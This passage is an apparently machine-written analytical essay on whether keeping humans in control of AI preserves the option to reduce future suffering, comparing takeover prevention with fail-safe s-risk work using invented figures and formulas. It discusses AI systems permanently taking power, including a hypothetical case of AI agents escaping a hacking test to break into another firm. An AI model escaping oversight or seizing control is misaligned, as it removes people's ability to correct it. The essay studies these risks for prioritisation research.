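# Does keeping humans in control of AI preserve the option to reduce suffering later?

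## The claim that human control keeps open a way to reduce suffering

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety worry most that very large numbers of humans, animals or digital beings could suffer for a very long time. They can do two kinds of work to reduce this risk. Prevention makes it less likely that humans lose control of the world to AI systems. Fail-safe work reduces the suffering that would follow such a loss, without making the loss less likely. Funders have limited money and researchers have limited time, so they have to divide their efforts between the two.

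Some people argue that comparing them only by how much suffering each averts directly undersells prevention, because humans who stay in control also keep the option to notice suffering later and do something about it. Option value is the worth an action has because it leaves a later choice open, on top of what it achieves directly.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues for fail-safe work, which aims to avoid the worst outcomes. A really good outcome requires the right group to build the first superintelligent AI, know how to give it good values, have a satisfactory account of what those values are, and guard the system against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor says that avoiding the worst outcomes should take much less, and that few people were working on it. One of Gloor's proposals is a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if an AI system's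 main goal fails certain safety criteria.

All this assumes that some AI failures are much worse than others. If they were all equally bad, fail-safe work could not make a failure less bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) similarly argues, about the long-term future in general, that focusing only on preventing existential catastrophe would make sense if likely futures were dichotomous in value, but that many interventions matter in other ways.

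### What counts as losing control

In this argument, an AI failure is an event that permanently transfers the power to decide how the world goes from humans to AI systems. Human control means only that some humans still have that power, even if they are few or bad. A world ruled by a dictator through obedient AI systems is therefore under human control, so the claim that control preserves the option to reduce suffering applies to that world too.

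Severity is the amount of suffering an outcome contains. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Lock-in is a point after which the values or institutions that shape the future are very unlikely to change. An AI failure could cause lock-in, and so could a human regime that makes itself permanent.

The word "permanently" excludes many events that newspapers would call AI failures. Suppose a company is testing the hacking ability of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), and some of them escape the test and break into another firm's computers. The firm notices after a few days. The company traces the attack to its own agents, shuts them down and stops training similar systems until it understands what went wrong. The incident would be alarming and might do a lot of damage, but people would still be deciding what happened next.

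*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that when safety depends on people stepping in, they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or restrict the activity. In the imagined break-in, the information comes late, but the company still has time to respond and can still shut its agents down. The paper also explains how control could be lost without any dramatic event. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. If everyone who matters were permanently in that position, humans would have lost control despite still having that authority.

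### The claim in four steps

The argument for giving prevention extra credit runs like this:

1. Humans who keep control can reduce suffering later.
2. An AI failure ends that ability.
3. So prevention lowers expected severity as well as the probability of failure.
4. So prevention deserves more of the effort than its direct effect suggests.

Step 2 follows almost directly from the definition of AI failure, because people who have permanently lost the power to decide cannot use it. An AI system might still reduce suffering for its own reasons, but that would not be an option humans had. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on step 1, especially on the word "can", which covers both being able to reduce suffering and actually doing so.

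Some invented numbers illustrate step 3. Suppose human-controlled futures are either mild, with a probability of 0.8, or severe, with a probability of 0.2. If nobody later acts to reduce suffering, mild futures contain 1 unit of it and severe futures contain 20. The expected suffering, meaning the average weighted by probability, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 units, and 4 of those come from the severe futures. If people in control later remove a quarter of the total, they remove 1.2 units and leave 3.6. Avoiding an AI failure is then worth 1.2 units more than it seemed to be, however much suffering the failure would have brought. A programme that lowers the probability of failure by one percentage point is therefore worth an extra 0.012 units. A fail-safe programme gains no extra value, since its benefits arrive only in worlds where humans no longer have the option to reduce suffering.

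Step 4 leaves open whether prevention is worth more than fail-safe work. Even if prevention is worth more than people thought, fail-safe work could be worth more still if a given amount of money barely changes the probability of failure but greatly changes what a failure would be like. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* reprints a passage in which Anthony DiGiovanni makes the same point about extinction risks from AI. He argues that, to the extent that averting s-risks is more tractable than making sure that AI systems never want to disempower humans, option value does not necessarily favour working on the latter.

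### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than the debate about AI and suffering. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) suggests that people today may be badly confused about what is valuable. If so, he argues, there is "great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly, which requires avoiding any existential catastrophe.

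Bostrom also says that before later people use the option, they should have far more intelligence, knowledge and sound judgement than people have now. They should also be far better at solving problems of global coordination, have far more technology and resources, and have values that have not become corrupted along the way. Coordination and technology let people do more things, knowledge lets them predict what each would lead to, and uncorrupted values make them want the right one. The first statement of the argument therefore already set demanding conditions, which survival alone does not meet.

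*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014), a thesis about how to act when unsure what is right, gave the argument the form in which most people later met it. If humanity continues, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of having a much smaller population. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody can decide to bring it back. In a 2018 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is of value, which would be very little time if humanity is to last for billions of years.

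A choice can have value before anyone makes it, as *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates with an ice cream seller named Jonny. He can reserve a stall by the beach for $10. He would sell fifty cones at a profit of $1 each on a sunny day and none on a rainy day, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely. If he has to decide now, reserving the stall is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15 on average, so he reserves it. If he can learn the weather first, he reserves it only for a sunny day, and the average rises to 0.5 × $40 = $20, so learning the weather before choosing is worth $5 to him.

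They add that the forecast is useless if Jonny would do the same thing whatever he learned, or if he is so lazy that he will never reserve the stall, however good the reasons. The argument for keeping humanity's options open has the same structure, with the value of the long-term future in place of the weather and humanity's descendants in place of Jonny. Its most awkward problem is that those descendants might not act on what they learn.

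In the extinction debate the choice in question was usually about space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reason that the universe has room for vastly more beings than the Earth, so that nearly all the beings one should expect to exist live in futures where humanity or its successors settle space. Later people may be in a better position to judge whether settlement would do more harm than good, and if they find that it would, they can refrain or stop. If humanity dies out first, nobody gets to make that decision. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit MacAskill with the argument, and go on to judge its value fairly moderate.)

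A section of Rozendal's 2019 thesis, also circulated separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, analyses the argument by treating civilisation as an asset. An asset normally has high option value when its owner is very unsure whether they will need it and cannot get it back once it is gone. Civilisation seems to meet both conditions. Another intelligent species might evolve in the several hundred million years that the Earth has left, but nobody could choose to make that happen. Rozendal adds that the owner must also be able to act on what they learn, and thinks the argument is weakest there because future people would need both the ability and the motivation to change course.

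### What changes when AI failure takes the place of extinction

Bostrom's version covers more than extinction. He defines an existential catastrophe to include the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a permanent AI takeover would presumably count. Later writers narrowed the argument to extinction. Rozendal does so explicitly, and a commenter under *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* complains that people say "the option value argument" when they mean only the extinction version. In the same thread, the post's author states something close to the version about control, that future people can coordinate to prevent s-risks as long as people prevent undesirable lock-ins in the near term. The author thought this might be "a weird argument for someone to make", but it makes a fair amount of sense if the alternative to human control is a world run by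 AI systems rather than by nobody.

This difference in the alternative matters most to people who care chiefly about suffering. For someone who cares about nothing else, and setting aside wild animals and any later civilisation, a pandemic that kills every human leaves a world with no suffering. Human survival with the option to reduce suffering later can at best equal that, if later people bring suffering down to zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss one exception, which is that the universe may already contain suffering that future people could relieve. Otherwise, in the extinction version, the option only limits the suffering that survival might cause.

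Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it likely that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those people wanted it to have, would settle space, and that it might create many digital minds as tools without caring how they fare. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a broader view of survival, on which what matters is whose values govern the future. Present human values are no doubt badly mistaken in places, but the alternatives are the indifference of nature or the values of some successor species, and neither inspires much confidence.

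When both outcomes involve suffering, the option to reduce it later can change which is better. In the invented example, human control brings 4.8 units of suffering. If an AI failure would bring 4 units, control looks worse before counting the option, and someone who cared only about suffering would have no reason to fund preventing the failure. If people in control later removed a quarter of the suffering, control would be better, at 3.6 units. If an AI failure would instead bring 100 units, prevention would look good with or without the option, and the 1.2 units removed would make little difference.

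People can also use the option to reduce suffering a little at a time. A government that bans one cruel practice, or a company that stops building one kind of digital worker that may be able to suffer, has used it a little even if nobody follows. To call off space settlement, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out, a civilisation might have to act against strong economic incentives and make sure that not a single agent goes ahead. Piecemeal steps are much easier than a collective decision never to leave the Earth, let alone to die out, which makes step 1 easier to believe than its counterpart in the extinction debate. But this doesn't tell us whether people would take such steps where the suffering is greatest.

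### Two objections and the estimates they call for

The first objection is that people who keep control may not choose to reduce suffering, because they don't care about it, care more about other things, or profit from whatever causes it. The second is that lock-in can remove the choice with or without an AI failure. For example, groups of people might settle distant parts of space before thinking it through and end up too far apart to coordinate.

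Both objections are matters of degree, so somebody dividing a budget needs rough numbers for them:

- How likely is it that the option still exists when people come to need it, above all in the severe futures, where most of the suffering under human control is?
- If it does exist, how likely are the people in charge to use it? These are the people who would in fact hold power, who may be quite unlike the people making the grant.
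- If they use it, what share of the suffering could they remove? Some of it may be too expensive to end, or too far away.
- How much suffering would an AI failure bring? Gloor distinguishes AI that nobody controls from near misses, where the designers almost succeed, and thinks that near misses may be the worse of the two.
- How far would the money move the probability of an AI failure if it went to prevention, and how far would it lower the severity of one if it went to fail-safe work?

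The quarter in the example above stands in for the answers to the first three questions.

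## Writing the option into the comparison between prevention and fail-safe work

Since the 1970s, environmental economists have studied the value of keeping a choice open when one of the alternatives is permanent. A funder who wants to quantify the option under human control can start from their answer but has to change one assumption, because the people who decide later will not be the people who pay for the work now.

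### When an open choice has value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a wild valley for a dam. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis estimates the average benefit of the dam and of the untouched valley, and recommends whichever is larger. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of such a project, so an efficient policy would restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris with public forests in its way. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The averages leave out that a government can't restore the valley after flooding it, but if it waits, it can still build the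 dam in ten years, when it may know more.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a small example. An owner can keep a forest or clear it for farming in each of two periods. Keeping it throughout pays 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable (it might hold useful genetic information) and 60 if it does not. Keeping it now and clearing it later pays 140 either way. An owner who keeps the forest now and decides later, once its value is known, therefore gets 320 or 140. If the forest turns out not to be very valuable, that is 80 more than the owner would get by committing today to keep it for good, and otherwise the two are equal.

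Economists call the gain from learning before an irreversible choice quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, write it as the same kind of difference that the weather forecast made to Jonny, the ice cream seller. An owner who learns first can pick the larger payoff in each case, and an owner who learns nothing can only pick the larger average:

quasi-option value = (average of the larger payoffs) − (larger of the average payoffs)

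If the two kinds of forest are equally likely, taking the larger payoff for each kind gives an average of (320 + 140) / 2 = 230. The best average from a single plan is 190, from keeping the forest throughout. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40, which is half of the 80 the owner saves in the bad case.

The gain can matter even when the option looks unpromising. In a partly hypothetical example from Fisher and Hanemann, a wild relative of maize growing in the mountains of Mexico might help breeders produce maize that grows back every year. They assume that preserving the land has only a 25% chance of bringing any benefit. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option is still worth $0.328 billion, so they conclude that the land should be developed only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of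 preservation by more than that amount.

Arrow and Fisher, as quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), thought that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are then weighed against its costs in the usual way, so one should not always keep choices open. The few estimates of how large the effect is in practice vary a lot. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value favoured more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. It also describes a small survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what people would pay on average for improvements.

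An option has value only if the alternative is irreversible, relevant information emerges before the later decision, and whoever makes that decision acts on the information.

AI failure meets the irreversibility condition by definition. MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that reversibility is otherwise a matter of degree. An effect may fade when people stop sustaining it, or they may be able to undo part of it. Changes made under human control can also be hard to reverse, so a funder who assumes that human control keeps every option open will overvalue it. MichaelA adds that delay often has drawbacks, and that it is better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Here, one drawback is any suffering that occurs while people decide.

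In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann separate information that arrives whether or not anyone develops the land from information that only development can produce. Biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without destroying its habitat, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Digital minds could be more like oil, in that people may have to build and study a few systems of a given kind to find out whether they suffer. If they do, some suffering will happen before anyone knows about it, and no later decision can undo it.

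### Weisbrod's older meaning of option value

The economist Burton Weisbrod had introduced a different idea in 1964. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) retells his example of a private park with a unique attraction, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money, so closing the park looks efficient. But some people who are not visiting now would pay to be able to visit one day, and the owner has no way to charge them. Their willingness to pay is option value in Weisbrod's sense, and it counts even if they never go.

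According to *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993), later research traced this value to risk aversion, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. One of Weisbrod's defenders compared the payment to an insurance premium. Arrow and Fisher, by contrast, derived their value for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. By 1980, Reiling and Anderson were complaining that people confused the two ideas, and wanted them to have different names.

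A funder can give prevention credit for the option even if they weight every unit of suffering equally and aren't averse to risk itself. A funder who would pay extra to avoid the very worst futures has a further reason to act, but that reason belongs in how they weigh outcomes, because including it in the option's value as well would count it twice.

### What changes when someone else makes the later choice

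Suppose that a future is worth either +10 or −10, with equal chance, and that closing it now gives 0. These numbers are invented, and the +10 would mean nothing to someone who counts only suffering, but the example isolates the later decision. If nobody ever intervenes, keeping the future open is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as closing it. Now suppose that later people learn which kind of future it is and stop the bad one with chance c. Keeping it open is then worth

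0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × (1 − c) × 10 = 5c.

Economists in this tradition implicitly set c at 1. In their 1985 model, Fisher and Hanemann assume that the second-period decision is the best one available given the first. In Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), the decision-maker expects to choose again later with better information, and then does so. In Graham-Tomasi's more general model, one person picks a plan for all periods at once. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports that laboratory subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry's result predicts, but they too were keeping options open for their own future choices.

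That assumption is reasonable for a forest owner but much less so for a funder who supports prevention today, because whoever holds power in fifty or five hundred years will make the later decision.

A short forum comment handles this better than the formal models do. In *The option value of civilization*, the forum user technicalities (2019) shared a letter that treated humanity's future as a kind of financial option. A commenter, Kit, objected that option-pricing formulas assume people can buy and sell the underlying asset, which nobody can do with the future. Kit suggested an ordinary expected-value calculation instead, with one probability that future actors let the world continue if it is good and another that they let it continue if it is bad.

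Kit's version also needs the probability, e, that later people close a good future, by mistake or on purpose. Keeping the future open is then worth 5(c − e). If the decider is perfectly informed and shares the funder's values, c = 1 and e = 0, so the option is worth 5. If deciders ignore what the future is worth, c equals e and the option is worth nothing, however often they intervene. The option is worth −5 if a ruler prefers the bad future and closes only the good one.

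This last case is an exception to a result that holds throughout the standard theory. Traeger observes that being able to learn cannot reduce the expected value of waiting. This must be true for a person who will act on their own aims, since they can always ignore what they learn. But someone else's ability to learn can reduce the value of waiting, because people who discover exactly what makes a mind suffer could use the discovery to cause suffering.

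Whether a future is worth keeping open at all can also depend on the size of c. Suppose the bad future has a probability of 0.6. With c = 1 and e = 0, keeping it open is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it should stay open. If c falls to 0.2, keeping it open is worth 4 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = −0.8, so closing it is better. The two choices are equally good when c is one third. An analyst who applied the standard theory unchanged would miss this threshold.

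Traeger also separates quasi-option value from what he calls simple option value, the value of being able to act later even without learning anything new. With a 0.6 chance of the bad future, leaving it open and never closing it is worth 4 − 6 = −2. Leaving it open and closing it later without learning anything is worth 0, a gain of 2. Learning first and then closing it only if it is bad is worth 4, a further gain of 4. Both gains count in the argument about human control, because people may one day end some kinds of suffering after a discovery and others for reasons many people already accept.

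### A formula for expected suffering

Modelling the choice as simply whether or not to close the future is too crude, because most of what matters here comes in degrees. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when development can stop at any level between none and all. Similarly, later people may remove some suffering and leave the rest. The comparison needs six symbols, and all the values in this table are invented for illustration.

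| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability of an AI failure | 0.2 |
| L | expected suffering if an AI failure happens | 10 |
| D | expected suffering under human control if nobody later acts to reduce it | 4.8 |
| u | share of D that people later remove | 0.72 |
| x | amount by which a prevention programme lowers p | 0.01 |
| f | fraction by which a fail-safe programme lowers L | 0.04 |

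The value of D is the average over mild and severe futures from the earlier example. Averaging over worlds with and without an AI failure gives:

expected suffering = pL + (1 − p)D(1 − u)

A prevention programme moves a probability of x from the AI-failure world to the human-controlled one. Each unit of probability that moves replaces L with D(1 − u), so the programme gains

x(L − D(1 − u)) = x(L − D) + xDu.

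The term x(L − D) is the gain from prevention if nobody ever used the option, and xDu is what the option adds. A fail-safe programme does not change the probabilities. It removes a fraction f of L if an AI failure happens, for a gain of p f L. As before, the option adds nothing to fail-safe work, so u does not appear in that gain.

It is easy to forget to multiply Du by x. Fisher and Hanemann describe option value as a conditional value of information, meaning what learning is worth to someone who has kept the choice open. Similarly, Du is what the option is worth if humans keep control. With the invented values, Du is 4.8 × 0.72 = 3.456 units, which seems large compared with an L of 10. But a programme that lowers the probability of AI failure by one percentage point adds only a hundredth of that, or about 0.035 units.

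Suppose the same grant would pay for either programme. Without the option, prevention gains 0.01 × (10 − 4.8) = 0.052 units and fail-safe work gains 0.2 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.080, so fail-safe work looks clearly better. With the option and u = 0.72, later people leave 4.8 × 0.28 = 1.344 units under human control, so prevention gains 0.01 × (10 − 1.344) ≈ 0.087 and ranks above fail-safe work.

Prevention overtakes fail-safe work only if u is fairly large. The two programmes tie when 0.052 + 0.048u = 0.080, which gives u ≈ 0.58. If u is a quarter, as in the earlier example, the gain from prevention rises to only 0.064, still below the 0.080 from fail-safe work. The 0.72 is also an average over human-controlled futures, which is misleading if people do little in the futures with the most suffering.

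Changing L shows where the option matters. The table keeps the other values the same.

| L | Prevention, no option | Prevention, u = 0.72 | Fail-safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.008 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.952 | 0.987 | 0.800 |

The option adds about 0.035 in every row, because xDu does not depend on L. When L is 4, the option turns prevention from slightly harmful to helpful, as in the earlier example, but fail-safe work is still a little better. With these numbers, the option changes the ranking only if L is between about 6.7 and 24. A funder who is confident that an AI failure would be far worse than anything under human control can therefore skip much of the argument about options and focus on estimating x and f.

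If a funder pays for both prevention and fail-safe work, each makes the other slightly less valuable, because prevention leaves fewer AI failures to soften and fail-safe work leaves less harm to prevent. The overlap is x f L, or 0.004 units here, which is small enough to ignore for programmes of this size but matters for larger ones.

D and u should describe the human-controlled futures that the prevention programme adds, which may differ from the average human-controlled future. If a small group kept control of the AI systems in some of them by seizing power from everyone else, D may be higher and u lower in those futures.

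### Breaking u into parts

A single guess at u hides several questions that need different kinds of evidence. It is easier to estimate the parts:

u = a × w × r − g

Here a is the chance that the choice is still open when people need it, w is the chance that those in control use it if it is open, and r is the share of the suffering they can remove by using it. The last part, g, is the suffering that people deliberately add, as a share of D. In the two-period example, c was a × w, and r was 1 because closing the future ended everything bad in it.

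The "if" in each definition prevents double counting. If an estimate of the chance that people will use the option already allows for the chance that it has closed, multiplying by a counts lock-in twice. Learning also has to be counted, most naturally in w, because people have to notice suffering before they can choose to end it, but a lack of knowledge about how to end it belongs in r.

Because a, w and r are multiplied together, u falls quickly as they drop. If each is 0.9, their product is 0.729, and a g of 0.009 brings u to 0.72. Reaching the value that reversed the ranking therefore requires about 90% for each factor and almost no cruelty. If each factor is 0.7, which many people would call optimistic, the product is 0.343, and fail-safe work ranks higher even if g is zero. The factors must average about 0.84 to break even.

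Deliberate harm can put fail-safe work ahead even when the three factors are high. If they stay at 0.9 but g is 0.2, meaning that people who enjoy or profit from suffering add a fifth to what would otherwise occur, then u is 0.529, prevention gains about 0.077, and fail-safe work is ahead again at 0.080. If g is larger than a × w × r, u is negative, and there is more suffering under human control than in a forecast that assumed nobody would intervene.

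This works only if D excludes deliberate harm. A forecaster whose estimate of D already includes harm by torturers should set g to zero.

### Adding the option to a forecast that already includes it

The formula includes the option in prevention's value only if D is the amount of suffering in a world where nobody later acts to reduce it. Many natural estimates of future suffering already assume some action. People who are asked how much suffering there will be in three centuries if humans stay in control will probably imagine some reforms along the way, so their answers will be estimates of D(1 − u) rather than D.

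Economists have met the same problem. In the forest example, the 230 that an owner expects from waiting already includes the 40 of quasi-option value, so adding the 40 again to get 270 would count it twice. In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann agree with A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate component of benefit, provided the analyst allows properly for the prospect of learning. Freeman and colleagues, quoted by the OECD, call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures" and add that a decision-maker who already follows the best sequence of choices has no reason to calculate it.

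Counting the same later reforms twice can look harmless in a model of prevention. One row of a spreadsheet holds a forecast of suffering under human control, which already includes those reforms, and a later row is called something like "option value of human control". In the running example, u = 0.4, which is too low for prevention to beat fail-safe work. The forecast is 4.8 × 0.6 = 2.88 units, so the correct gain from prevention is 0.01 × (10 − 2.88) ≈ 0.071. If the analyst then adds xDu, which is 0.019, the total rises to 0.090 and prevention appears to beat fail-safe work. Treating 2.88 as D and multiplying it by 0.6 again gives a gain of about 0.083, which also puts prevention ahead. Either error leads the funder to pay for the wrong programme.

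The opposite mistake is to estimate D from present trends, assuming nobody will act, and leave out u. Arrow, Fisher and Henry were correcting a similar mistake. An analyst can avoid both errors by asking a forecaster how much suffering they expect under human control, and how much they would expect if nobody did anything further to reduce it. The difference is Du. If the forecaster can give only the first number, the analyst should subtract it from L, multiply the result by x, and add nothing for the option.

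### Counting knowledge that nobody uses

In Fisher and Hanemann's formula for quasi-option value, the owner always picks the larger payoff once they know which one it is. Applying this step to humanity's future means assuming that people will act on what they learn.

Suppose someone expects research on consciousness to continue, gives a 90% chance that people will eventually know which beings suffer, and enters 0.9 as u. This assumes that people will act on what they know. Prevention then seems to gain 0.052 + 0.048 × 0.9 ≈ 0.095 units, well ahead of fail-safe work. But if there is only a 30% chance that those in power would act on the knowledge, u is 0.27 and prevention gains about 0.065, assuming the choice is certain to stay open and acting would remove all the suffering. Even excellent research would then add only a little to the case for prevention.

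People can make the same error by treating the length of a reflection period as a measure of the option's value. MacAskill's 10,000 years of reflection would raise the chance that humanity finds out what is valuable, but a longer period helps only to the extent that it makes action more likely too. It can also reduce the option's value if lock-in gets more likely the longer people wait.

An analyst can test a model for this by setting w to zero, so that those in control never act on anything they learn. The option should then be worth nothing, or have negative value if g is positive. If prevention still gets extra credit, the model assigns value to knowledge alone.

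## Checking whether the option exists in the futures with the most suffering

Suppose a funder believes that people who keep control will remove 72% of the suffering in an average future. They might remove 72% in every future, or 90% in four-fifths of futures and none in the rest. If the rest hold most of the suffering, keeping people in control is worth much less than the average suggests. Several writers on the long-term future expect something like this, with people removing little of the suffering in the worst futures.

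### Why people who would help rarely inherit terrible futures

Their objection goes like this:

1. People reduce suffering on a large scale only if they are able to and want to.
2. People who are able to and want to will mostly not let enormous suffering arise in the first place.
3. So most suffering lies in futures where the people in charge lack the ability, the motivation or both.
4. In those futures, nobody uses the option.
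5. So the option removes much less suffering than one would guess from how often people use it.

Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* that keeping humanity going has option value only if later people have both the motivation and the ability to change course. That ability includes coordinating with others as well as physical power. But a humanity that was wise, powerful and coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The futures worth worrying about come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise or uncoordinated. Rozendal also points out that Bostrom's original argument treats survival as necessary for a wise and powerful humanity but never considers that the survivors might be unwise.

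Rozendal's account leaves some option value. A wise humanity might occasionally find that its future looks bad and have no way to improve it except by dying out, or a small altruistic group might act alone. But a small group could also use the same power to ruin a future that was going very well.

Gloor reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in a passage reprinted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. He is answering people who think that a credence of only 1% to 20% in views that value creating good futures is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, and who expect later generations to settle the moral questions and act on the answer. Gloor replies that leaving the moral questions to later generations guarantees that people act on a concern for suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", because if careful and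 modest altruists end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control.

Rozendal's bad futures and Gloor's need different remedies. If rulers don't care about suffering, the option is open but they don't use it, so w, the chance that people use it, is low. If events pass a point of no return, even kind people can't do much, so a, the chance that the option is still open, is low. Either problem can bring u close to zero in severe futures, but teaching rulers to care would help only with the first.

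A commenter under the same post thinks even thoughtful human rulers could make terrible choices. They might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits, believe strongly in retribution, or punish outsiders harshly. The commenter compares them to AI systems built to fill the universe with paperclips that first reflect at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. If this is right, a u of 0.9 is too optimistic even for the mild futures.

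Several people make the objection, which is weaker evidence than it looks because they did not all reach it independently. Rozendal cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and reports in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* having first learned the arguments from people at the EA Foundation. None of these writers has data on how rulers behave in terrible futures, and it is hard to see how anyone could. They are reasoning about which kinds of people would let such futures happen.

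### What Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 0.07 means

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most detailed account of what later people would need in order to use the option. In their version, the option is to refrain from settling space. Leaving that decision to later people helps only if they would make it better than people today. They could do so by having better values, by understanding better what settlement would be like, or by being more willing and able to act on moral reasons. But to hold back, they would have to pass a threshold, possibly a high one, in all three, and progress short of it would achieve nothing. People who did pass it would probably settle space fairly well if they went ahead.

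They illustrate this with invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that, after ideal reflection, one would care mainly about preventing bad things, and a 50% chance that one would hold a balanced view that also values creating good ones. Independently, there is a 50% chance that the future belongs to indifferent people and a 50% chance that it belongs to people who share one's reflected values. The value of settling space in each case is:

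| One's view after reflection | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The option changes only the −10, which becomes 0 because good people refrain from settling. Each case has a probability of a quarter, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent people also refrained whenever settling was bad, the option would be worth (10 + 100 + 5) / 4 = 28.75. Its actual value is less than a tenth of that because it doesn't prevent the −100.

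Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option and found it was worth 0.07, using a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, in arbitrary units. Their article gives only this range and the result, but they explain in a footnote that option value is larger for someone who expects their moral views to change a lot on reflection, who expects later people to understand the facts much better, or whose doubt about the future is mainly moral. Someone whose doubt comes from thinking that future people may not be altruistic at all should give the option no value.

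By a rough calculation, 0.07 is about a third of what a perfect decision-maker could achieve. If the value of the future follows a bell curve centred on zero, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.55. Someone who stopped every bad future and no good one would then add about 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 on average.

Later people could achieve that third in very different ways. They might stop a third of all bad futures, regardless of severity. Or they might stop every bad future with a value no worse than about −0.48, which is roughly three fifths of the bad ones, and none of the rest. Both give 0.07. The second fits the argument about thresholds better, but it leaves all the worst futures untouched. A funder who cares about suffering therefore can't infer u from the 0.07, which also offsets bad things with good ones.

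### What the objection does to the comparison

In the running example, with its invented numbers, the objection might look like this:

| Kind of human-controlled future | Probability | D | u | Suffering removed × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The average u is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, and the average D is 4.8. Multiplying the averages suggests that people remove 3.46 units of suffering. They actually remove 0.72 units. (This number matches the average u only because D is 1 in the mild futures and u is 0 in the severe ones.)

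Statisticians would describe the error as ignoring a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The correct average is

average of u × D = (average u) × (average D) + covariance of u and D,

and here 0.72 = 3.456 − 2.736. The covariance is negative because u is low where D is high.

A funder can avoid the problem by weighting each u by the share of expected suffering it applies to. Mild futures hold a sixth of that suffering (0.8 of 4.8 units) and severe futures hold the rest. The weighted average is therefore 0.9 / 6 = 0.15, compared with the naive average of 0.72. This means 4.08 units of suffering remain under human control, so the prevention programme gains 0.01 × (10 − 4.08) ≈ 0.059 units. That is less than the fail-safe programme's gain of 0.080, whereas the naive average put the prevention programme ahead with a gain of 0.087.

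For the same reason, a change in u matters much more in severe futures than in mild ones. Raising u by ten percentage points in severe futures removes 0.2 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.4 units. The same rise in mild futures removes 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.08 units, a fifth as much. Prevention ties with fail-safe work when the weighted u is about 0.58. Even if people removed all the suffering from mild futures, they would still have to remove half of it from severe ones to reach that figure. A funder estimating u should therefore put most of the effort into severe futures, even though they are less likely.

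The covariance could also be positive if people overlook small harms and organise against enormous ones. If they removed 30% of the suffering in mild futures and 70% in severe ones, the average u would be 0.38, and multiplying the averages would give 1.82 units removed. The true figure would be 3.04, and prevention would gain about 0.082, slightly more than fail-safe work. None of the writers above expects this pattern, but it shows that a funder needs a view about who would hold power in severe futures before using any average.

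Averaging the parts of u separately causes a different error, which can make u too low. Suppose that in half of all futures the option is open, people use it and it removes all the suffering, while in the other half all three fail. Each of a, w and r averages 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.125. But u is 1 in half the futures and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.5. It is safer to estimate a, w and r together for one kind of future at a time, multiply them, and only then combine the results across futures.

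### Whether terrible futures are terrible because nobody acted

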